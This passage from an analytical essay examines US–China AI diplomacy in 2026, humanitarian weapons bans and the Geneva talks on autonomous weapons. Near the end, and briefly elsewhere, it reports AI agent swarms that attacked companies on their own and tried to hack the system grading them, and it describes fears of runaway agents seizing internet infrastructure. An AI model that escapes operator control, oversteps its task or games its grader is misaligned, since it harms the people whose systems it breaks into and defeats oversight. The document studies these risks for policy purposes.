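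Chinese officials doubted that the United States adequately regulated its most advanced models. In preparatory meetings, they repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks, which they regarded as a major outcome of the summit.

Xi's visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House then announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, to meet next by November, and a channel for the two countries to communicate about incidents. It called both by the initials SI, for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for superintelligence in the researchers' sense. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the incident channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, but it reported no major breakthroughs.

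The agreement put no limits on what either country could build. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (November 2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The two sides also described the purpose a little differently. Xi said during the visit that AI should always remain "under human control". But his foreign minister, Wang Yi, summed up the agreement as a commitment to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, but an AI agent can escape from a company whose staff all mean well. Wang also listed principles for relations as a whole, including not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive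 China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump's aim of winning in AI is hard to reconcile with that principle. Two days after Wang's briefing, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to an Anadolu Agency headline (2026).

Of everything the two governments agreed, the incident channel best fits a fear of losing control of AI. As Bessent described it, each side would promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A government would promise this only if it thought its own companies might lose control of their systems, or at least wanted the other side to admit it when its companies did. The channel could also keep one government from mistaking such an incident for a deliberate attack. If a swarm of American agents broke into a Chinese power company, the intrusion might look like an attack by the American state. Bessent said the dialogue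 should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

The superpowers' 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is a more useful comparison for the channel than the Cold War hotline, which some have cited, because the agreement specified what each side had to report. Nobody has published an equivalent list for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, the governments had still not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

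A government can also only give a warning if it hears about the incident in time. In 1971 the superpowers' own armed forces held the weapons, whereas private companies own most frontier AI. News of an intrusion can also travel slowly, as it did with Australia's Medicare portal. A channel between capitals would have been little use in those three months unless OpenAI had noticed the breach and told Washington.

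Bessent expected more from the next meeting. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would let each country make its own AI safer while avoiding much of the problem with inspections, which would show each country what the other was building. Some tests could still reveal which dangerous abilities the testers had learned to look for.

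### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later he spoke only of a "major military operation".

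A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target and a ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile. A rule about major operations would cover neither and would forbid only something like an AI system starting a war. "Involved" could also mean several things, from a person choosing each target to a person approving a plan that software then carries out.

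The Chinese account mentions no agreement on military decisions, so it does not settle the question. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". It presented this as Xi's proposal and did not record Trump's answer. Beijing does not seem to have publicly confirmed Bessent's version since. The Chinese government may have left out a point it had accepted, or Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as an agreement. Bessent called it one of the trip's main achievements, so he had a reason to make it sound definite.

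| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | A channel for incidents; joint prevention of misuse and abuse |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People must take part in military decisions made with AI, or in major ones | Xi's call for AI to stay under human control; no mention of military decisions |

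The Shenzhen meeting changed little else. Trump rejected global regulation of AI that same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

Bessent said the understanding would survive the race for AI supremacy because it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An understanding limited in this way does not require anyone to slow AI development.

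It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as promised. The session was still pending on 17 November, and by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without holding a separate session. They may also have met in private. If the dialogue did not meet, the two governments missed the only deadline they had publicly set themselves on AI safety.

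### Russia and the United Nations

President Putin was in Shenzhen too. The three leaders issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI. The omission is a little surprising, because this would have been a natural place to extend the Lima pledge to Russia, which has more nuclear weapons than China and still operates Perimeter. But the declaration has only four short points and leaves out almost every other subject too.

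Many other governments have wanted a firmer commitment. In late 2025 a large majority of states in the UN General Assembly backed a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia both voted against it. The American vote does not mean that Washington wanted machines to launch missiles, because its own policy already kept people in charge of the decision. It is better evidence that the nuclear powers did not want other countries to tell them how to run their arsenals. (Autonomous weapons are the subject of separate UN talks.)

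Russia has been more active on civilian AI. In late November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to pass a Russian draft resolution on governing AI, sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, among others. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reported 47. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

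The resolution excludes military uses of AI, so it does not cover the systems whose failure Russia would have most reason to fear. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, said the resolution's supporters wanted a digital future free from the "dictates" of certain countries and corporations. He was describing a fear of depending on other people's technology, which a government can have even if it is entirely confident that it could control its own.

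### What Chen Yixin is afraid of

In mid-September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, published a long article on the dangers of AI in the journal of the cyberspace regulator. He is close to the centre of power, since his ministry runs foreign intelligence and the secret police. He was writing largely for officials who share responsibility for the subject, so the article is better evidence of what Chinese security officials care about than a toast at a summit, though he and his editors still chose what to publish.

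Chen listed six kinds of risk, starting with politics. He described AI as "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", in the translation that Martin quotes. He warned that "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives would use AI to invent political rumours, spread harmful information and stir up conflict, cheaply and in huge quantities.

Chen is worried about people who have full control of the AI. A model that always obeyed its user would not reassure him, and might alarm him more, because it would write whatever a dissident or a foreign intelligence officer asked for. Judged by what would end it, his worry is about regime security, since a censored model would help, and so would better surveillance of its users.

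His second risk was hacking. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China. He also left out China's own hacking, although Anthropic had reported days earlier that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to look for unknown flaws in security software. His other risks were espionage and data leaks, American restrictions on technology, the use of algorithms in governing society, and the effect of AI on war. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) also reports his complaint that AI was developing faster than laws and ethical standards.

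Neither Martin nor China Daily reports that Chen warned about an AI system escaping its operators' control. Two of his topics are related to that risk. Governments that hand social decisions to algorithms may gradually lose control of them, which is the passive kind of loss, and algorithms that increasingly determine how accurate a strike is could go wrong. But in China Daily's account of the military topic, Chen was mostly concerned that AI might determine who wins battles.

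To address these fears, he asked for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, new laws and a supervision platform that would monitor risks and give early warning. The platform could in principle detect runaway AI agents as well as rumours. He also wanted faster progress on Chinese chips and basic software, which would reduce dependence on the United States but would not make AI easier to stop.

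Chen did not propose slowing down either. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he called AI a strategic industry in which innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Cowhig points out that China meanwhile planned to spread AI through science, industry, public services and government under a national programme called AI Plus.

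A day after the article appeared, the regulator whose journal had printed it released the new framework, which listed loss of control among its core risks. The two documents need not conflict, since a regulator that employs technical experts is likely to notice different dangers than a secret police chief would. But they make it harder to tell what Xi means when he speaks of keeping AI "under human control". In a conversation with Trump he probably meant it in the regulator's sense, since the Americans were unlikely to agree to help protect the Communist Party from rumours. Officials in China can read the same phrase as an instruction to keep AI and its users under the Party's control.

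### Applying the four tests

The first test, what officials wrote to one another, is the hardest to apply because neither country has made public any papers on AI comparable to the minutes in which Nixon's advisers discussed germ weapons. The best substitute is what people briefed on the September talks told Reuters. Their accounts suggest that American officials were thinking mostly about cyberattacks and theft, with rogue agents as a newer worry. Chinese officials badly wanted the talks, perhaps because they feared uncontrolled AI, but they would also have wanted a successful summit and recognition as America's equal.

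The timing gives the control motive more support, because Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel within weeks of learning that hundreds of agents had attacked a company on their own. But the incidents cannot explain why the two sides were talking, because the May summit had already created new channels and Trump had already invited Xi to Washington for the autumn. They probably explain what the agreement was about better than why it was reached. In China, written warnings about loss of control appeared in 2025, before the incidents, but the incidents may have led regulators to pay more attention to agents.

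Neither the United States nor China has given up AI systems that it could not reliably stop, or delayed them until it could. The United States relies on voluntary reviews, and China's stricter rules apply mainly to services for the public. American restrictions on chips slow some AI development in China, but they show fear of a rival rather than fear of losing control of America's own AI. Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best that Chinese companies could buy with a licence.

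The two governments have given up the option of letting a machine start a nuclear war and perhaps, if Bessent is right, a large conventional one. Neither is known to have wanted that option. Judged by Kahn's measure, sacrifice, the fear of losing control has so far led to a telephone line, some meetings and a promise about nuclear weapons. It had led to roughly as much between Washington and Moscow in 1963, when they set up the hotline, though by then Kennedy was also paying for locks on American weapons. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters to their competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

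The last test is whether restraint survived when the rival did not reciprocate. It did on nuclear launches, where the United States kept its commitment to human control for two years before China joined it. This was easy, as it was for Kennedy to lock American weapons without waiting for Moscow. There has been no government restraint on frontier AI to test. Trump has treated Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down, and Chinese commentators have made equal treatment a condition. A government that would hold back if its rival did would likely set that condition, but so would one that simply wants to avoid being contained. An American offer that bound American companies as tightly as Chinese ones would help show which is true, but so far only people outside government have proposed anything like it.

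## How does this motive compare with the humanitarian case for limiting weapons?

People outside government have had more success limiting weapons when they have argued about the harm to victims than when they have warned about losing control. Since the 1990s, charities and smaller states have helped to win four treaties that each ban a kind of weapon because of the suffering it causes. Limits that come from fear of losing control have usually started with the governments that own the technology.

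### How a ban campaign works

The campaign against land mines became the model for the humanitarian case. An anti-personnel mine explodes when a soldier or a child steps on it, and it can do so decades after a war has ended. Surgeons, aid workers and mine clearers documented the injuries. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities, used this evidence to argue for a complete ban.

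Governments were already discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. A single state can therefore block a proposal, and in 1996 the members agreed only to restrict mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states in Ottawa and ended it by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how a group of small and middle powers then worked with the charities to write the treaty outside the UN's disarmament forums. 122 countries signed it on 3 and 4 December 1997.

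Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. A treaty cannot bind a state that stays out, so campaigners also try to stigmatize mines, so that using, selling or financing them is embarrassing even for governments that never signed.

Campaigners for a landmine ban made military arguments as well as humanitarian ones. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts, which argued that mines had rarely decided a battle and had often injured the troops who laid them. Fifteen retired American generals called a ban "militarily responsible" in an open letter to President Clinton. But danger to the user was a supporting argument, and it is unlikely to have brought 122 governments to Ottawa without the evidence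 of maimed civilians.

### Four bans and the great powers

CCW members adopted the blinding-laser protocol in October 1995, before the land-mine ban, and more major powers joined it. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had argued that blinding a soldier for life went far beyond any military need. The United States was developing such lasers, and a Chinese company was advertising one for sale.

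This ban was easy to accept partly because hardly any army depended on the weapon, and the protocol still allowed lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and dazzling people temporarily. Commanders could also imagine cheap lasers blinding their own pilots, which gave powerful states a selfish reason to agree. This was a fear of retaliation rather than of losing control, since an enemy would have to aim the laser.

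A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area, and those that fail to explode become something like land mines. After Israel used large numbers of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in 2006, Norway started talks outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and governments signed a ban in Oslo in December 2008. The ban is meant to prevent civilian suffering, but it allows weapons that are controllable enough. It exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each one seeks out a single target and can both destroy and deactivate itself.

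The nuclear ban treaty of July 2017 began with conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, and 122 states voted for it. Its preamble also mentions the danger of a detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design", so the case for it rests partly on the fear that led Kennedy to put locks on American weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has joined. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports that nuclear states have continued to resist disarmament commitments and increased spending on their arsenals.

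| Treaty | What it bans | Which great powers joined |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind permanently | The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France |
| Land-mine ban, 1997 | Anti-personnel mines | Britain and France |
| Cluster-munition ban, 2008 | Most cluster munitions | Britain and France |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Nuclear weapons | None |

Great powers were most willing to join these treaties when they needed the weapon least, much as Nixon was willing to give up biological weapons. But some members gave up far more than he did. Global Rift, citing the campaign's annual report, says that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Finland, which shares a long border with Russia, destroyed about a million.

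Stigma has also influenced states that did not join the bans. The United States never joined the land-mine ban because it wanted to keep mines for the defence of South Korea. But according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), it produced no new mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It did not transfer banned mines until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The last American maker of cluster bombs, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop production, partly because the political climate made it hard to get foreign sales approved.

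Stigma may not explain all of this American restraint. The United States had plenty of mines in storage, and after 1991 it mostly fought wars of invasion and occupation, where it had little use for mines. Global Rift claims that even the main countries outside the treaty largely avoided mines for years, but this overstates the restraint of Russia, which laid them in Chechnya.

### Leaving the treaties

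On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster-munition treaty. It said it needed every available means of defence against Russia, which had used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) still counted 124 countries as members that September, though this total seems to include states that have signed but not ratified.

Less than two weeks after Lithuania's exit, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the land-mine ban too. They argued that security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated" since they joined, according to ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty*. Lithuania's defence ministry said the recommendation was a strategic message that the four countries would use every possibility to strengthen deterrence.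 Finland's prime minister announced a similar plan in April.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine-ban treaty on 27 December 2025. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, gave the withdrawal dates as 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February for Poland. It acknowledged the five countries' "legitimate fears" but asked them to keep following the treaty's rules. Finland, Lithuania and Poland instead plan to make new mines.

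All five had joined when Russia seemed less threatening. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence research institute, notes that Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia and Latvia acceded in the next two years, and Finland joined only in 2012. They later decided that the danger of invasion outweighed the harm mines cause and that they could not safely give up a weapon that Russia kept, but none of them suggested that mines had become less cruel.

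The treaty's rules may have encouraged them to leave early. A member must give six months' notice and cannot withdraw while it is fighting a war. These rules are meant to keep the ban in force when armies are most tempted to break it, but they also give a government that fears war a reason to leave before one starts. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it told the other members that it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing. They replied that the treaty does not allow this.

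The United States also changed its policy on 2 December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the Biden administration's 2022 limits on mines. His memorandum allowed the armed forces to use mines anywhere in the world and let regional commanders decide when to lay "non-persistent" ones, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time.

The treaty has survived the five departures, which came to 3 per cent of its 166 members. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. But mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). At least 84 per cent of them were civilians, the group whose suffering inspired the ban.

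### The two motives compared

| | Control motive | Humanitarian motive |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Officials, officers and scientists in the states that own the technology | Charities, survivors and smaller states |
| Who joins | Owners, sometimes only one or two | Many states, but few that depend on the weapon |
| What they limit | The versions or uses they cannot direct or stop | Usually a whole class of weapon |
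| How breaches come to light | Intelligence, satellites and accidents | Casualties, field research and published reports |
| How long the limit lasts under threat | As long as it costs the owner little security | Distant members usually stay; exposed ones may leave |

These are tendencies, and some cases combine them. Scientists outside government warned about mirror bacteria, and thousands of scientists had petitioned against biological weapons before Nixon gave them up. Britain and France gave up cluster munitions that their armies had used.

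The difference in membership matters most when only a few states have the technology. The two members of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, while the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons has far more members but covers none of those weapons. Dozens of armies used mines and many factories could make them, so even a treaty without the great powers saved a great many lives. The number of states with land contaminated by anti-personnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024.

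Campaigners can detect breaches more easily because the weapons they oppose leave victims, usually in places that doctors and journalists can reach. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report that Global Rift's figures come from, named Myanmar and Russia among the states using mines extensively, though neither had joined the treaty. It can still be hard to say who laid a mine. Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow treaty member, of planting new mines along their border in 2025 after several Thai soldiers lost limbs, and Cambodia said the mines were old.

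A failure of control may leave no victims until it is too late. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could see that a germ laboratory was careless about changing its filters, and 13 years passed before foreign scientists examined the consequences. Governments can sometimes avoid this problem by limiting an event that others can see, such as a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Otherwise they have to trust each other's internal procedures or demand the kind of inspections that rivals find most threatening.

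Neither kind of limit is reliably better at holding when a state feels threatened. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. The rule protected both civilians and American troops, some of whom had been killed by their own side's bomblets in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon dropped the deadline in November 2017 because it did not have enough replacements and was worried about a war in Korea. In 2023 the United States sent older cluster munitions to Ukraine. The rule and the five countries' commitment to the land-mine ban failed for much the same reason, which was that officials thought they might soon need the weapons.

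Limits on a weapon usually last when the states that own it would want them even during a crisis. Locks on nuclear weapons have survived every change in relations with Moscow because a war makes a stolen or misfired weapon more dangerous. A ban on mines is hardest for a country to keep when it expects an invasion. The blinding-laser protocol has lasted too, but armies have rarely been tempted to break it.

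### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some have existed for decades, such as ship-mounted guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. AI makes it possible to give far more weapons this ability and to use them against people in complicated surroundings. Both the humanitarian motive and the fear of losing control apply to these weapons, because the same machine could kill civilians and could also attack the army that deployed it.

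Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the first major report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, in November 2012. It and the wider campaign, Stop Killer Robots, make three main objections to these weapons. The first is that machines may fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers, or to recognise someone who is surrendering. The second is that when a machine kills the wrong person, there may be nobody a court can fairly punish, because the commander did not choose the target and the programmer could not foresee the killing. The third is that letting a machine decide to end a life violates human dignity, because campaigners think a machine cannot understand the value of a life.

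Better engineering might answer the first objection, but it would not answer the third, because someone who believes that killing by machine is an insult to human dignity would object even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Clearer rules could partly answer the objection about accountability by making a commander responsible for whatever the machine does, though it might seem unjust to convict an officer for an error that nobody could have predicted.

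The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, and revised it in January 2023. The directive is mainly about failure. One of its stated purposes is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. The causes it lists include software errors, enemy hacking, jamming and unexpected situations on the battlefield.

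The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Designers must ensure that a weapon finishes its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, breaks off or requests instructions from an operator. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

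The American armed forces had already seen such failures. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, their highly automated Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The directive also tells commanders to obey the laws of war, and an unintended attack could also hit civilians, so the policy is not purely selfish. But it treats autonomy as a hazard to manage. It bans no type of weapon, and its requirement for "appropriate" human judgement leaves commanders to decide how much an attack needs.

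China has drawn a line that sounds stricter. In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

1. It is lethal.
2. It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
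5. It can learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

The third and fifth characteristics nearly define loss of control, while the fourth is closer to a humanitarian concern. An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend it at any time.

On the usual reading of China's definition, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Hardly any army would want a machine that killed at random and ignored an order to stop, so China would give up very little by rejecting such weapons. A drone that hunted down people of military age would still be acceptable if it had a working off switch. Rejecting the weapons that meet this definition, like rejecting Kahn's doomsday machine, is sincere enough, but it does not show how much useful capability a government would give up.

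### Geneva, November 2026

CCW members had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade when they met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin that year. He called autonomous weapons "merciless" and spoke of shielding civilians from carnage, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, raised both the humanitarian concern and the fear of losing control. He asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026).

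Most governments seem to have wanted binding rules, although the counts differ. Stop Killer Robots said 130 countries supported them and about a dozen opposed them. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) put the number of supporters at around 100. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable, which was to negotiate a treaty within a year. As with land mines, smaller and middle powers led, but this time they needed Russia and the United States to agree.

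*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the text grew weaker during the week. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed its main provisions to show they were still in dispute, and someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were discussing an "instrument" that need not be binding but would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three.

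The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, but did not decide what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any member can still block the result in 2028, so the agreement commits the great powers to little more than further meetings.

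Russia did the most to weaken the text. The United States also opposed binding rules, and had suggested taking five years over the next stage. Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, says both countries got what they wanted. But diplomats quoted by the Guardian said the Russians were filibustering while the Americans were looking for a compromise. The United States told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over such weapons in Shenzhen that week. It evidently did not think such an understanding required a treaty.

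China said it was willing to accept a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. This fits China's 2022 definition, since a protocol limited to weapons that nobody can terminate would barely restrict it. China might have resisted a broader text, but it never had to because Russia objected.

The positions of the leading European states are less clear. Bot Mutiny lists Britain, France and Germany among countries that preferred a nonbinding agreement. Yet two weeks earlier, Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) listed France and Germany among 50 states calling for a strict negotiating mandate. They may have wanted negotiations without a commitment to a binding result, or softened their position to win Russia over.

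### Which argument changes minds?

Polls suggest that people object to autonomous weapons mainly on moral grounds. In a December 2018 Ipsos survey of 26 countries, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons. Of the opponents, 66 per cent said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 per cent said that the weapons would be unaccountable. But a campaign group, Stop Killer Robots, commissioned the survey, and people do not always know what would change their minds. Experiments that give randomly chosen groups different information are a better test.

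The study closest to a direct comparison is *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by the political scientists Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka. They gave a large sample of Americans a scenario involving autonomous weapons and tested three concerns: accidents, responsibility for bad outcomes, and dignity. Respondents' beliefs about whether the weapon was more likely to make mistakes than one under human control significantly affected their support. The study found limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition.

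This favours arguments about reliability over arguments about principle, but not clearly the control motive over the humanitarian one. An error in such a scenario can kill civilians, so a respondent who worries about errors may be thinking of the victims. To separate the two motives, an experiment would have to vary who gets hurt, for example by describing one malfunction that kills the operator's own troops and another that kills the same number of foreign civilians.

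Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments on Americans for a 2016 article, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*. Respondents were more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Surveys that ask about these weapons in the abstract are therefore a poor guide to how many people would oppose them during an arms race.

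A survey about nuclear weapons produced a similar result. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a terrorist bomb laboratory in Syria. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did. Many people put the mission's success above their moral objection to the weapon, roughly as the governments of Finland and Poland did with mines.

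All three experiments tested the American public. Officials might react differently because they know more about the weapons and have careers and budgets at stake, and Chinese or Russian officials might differ from American ones. These results therefore don't show that a warning about malfunctions would have persuaded the Russian delegation in Geneva.

### Can the arguments be combined?

The two arguments can support the same rule. The Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, ban those designed to attack people, and restrict the rest. A general could accept the first ban because he worries about friendly fire, and campaigners could accept it because unpredictable weapons endanger civilians. Türk's appeal has the same structure. Governments do not need to agree on why they are signing. Arguments about military usefulness helped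 the land-mine campaign win over officers who would have ignored a moral appeal.

Engineers can sometimes make a weapon easier to control without removing the humanitarian objection to it. American policy on land mines is an example. From 2004 the United States planned to give up mines that stay active indefinitely and keep those that destroy or deactivate themselves. This policy, which is similar to the 1907 rule on drifting sea mines, removes most of the danger to an army that later has to cross its own minefield. It also gave Washington an argument for staying out of the ban, and it shifted the debate to self-destruct timers. Campaigners replied that a self-destructing mine is still indiscriminate while it is active.

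Autonomous weapons could follow the same path. The United States told CCW members in 2018 that automation might make attacks more accurate and so reduce civilian casualties. If that proves true, a campaign that had relied on the risk of malfunctions would lose its best argument and be left with little besides the dignity objection. The experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues suggests that the dignity objection might not persuade many people. Campaigners therefore have good reason to keep making the case about dignity and accountability, even though fear of accidents may win more support at first.

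Emphasising victims carries a different risk. Military powers may see a treaty as an attempt by states without the weapon to disarm those that have it, especially if smaller states have already written the text. In Geneva, some governments answered the humanitarian case by saying that existing humanitarian law was enough. That answer is harder to give to a warning about losing control, because a law against attacking civilians does not stop a drone from shooting at its own side.

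Løvold thinks states wanting a treaty will now have to negotiate elsewhere, as Canada did with land mines. They would then not need Russia's consent to ban weapons that target people. The states with the largest programmes would probably not join at first, and a treaty without them would have to rely on stigma. Stigma may be harder to build than it was for mines, because an autonomous drone can look exactly like one flown by a human, and its victims may never know which kind attacked them.

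## Could fear of losing control hold the great powers back from advanced AI?

Smaller states could ban land mines without the great powers, but they could do little about frontier AI, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of it. Any limit would depend mainly on Washington and Beijing. The argument that fear of losing control could lead them to hold back has five premises:

1. Both governments come to believe that their own AI systems could escape their control.
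2. Both judge this danger to be greater than the advantage of leading.
3. Engineers cannot remove the danger for less than restraint would cost.
4. Each government can check whether the other is holding back.
5. Each can make its own companies comply.

If each of the five premises had a 70 per cent chance of coming true and they were unrelated, the chance of all five coming true would be only about 17 per cent. But they are related, because a disaster that frightened both governments would also make them more willing to accept inspections and overrule their companies. Modest measures depend on only some of the premises.

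### Will both governments believe it?

A government can dismiss the danger as long as nothing terrible has happened. Officials may conclude from the incidents of 2026 that people can always stop a runaway system, much as Harold Brown took the false alarm of 1979 as evidence that the American warning system was sound. An incident serious enough to change their minds might also be impossible to stop. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave society exposed.

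In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) drew a more alarming lesson from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess, but it is specific enough to be tested.

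Governments can study AI failures more easily than epidemics. A company can read an agent's logs and replay the incident under different conditions, while nobody could release smallpox to see how far it would spread. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes companies disclose evidence about risks and lets government bodies check their claims. But evidence may not be enough, since the Soviet leadership kept its biological weapons programme after an accident that killed dozens of people. Beijing may also need to see a serious failure in a Chinese model before it holds back.

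### Is leading worth the danger?

When Nixon gave up biological weapons, his commanders hardly wanted them and nuclear weapons could do the same job. But AI is already useful to businesses, scientists and armies, and it has no comparable substitute.

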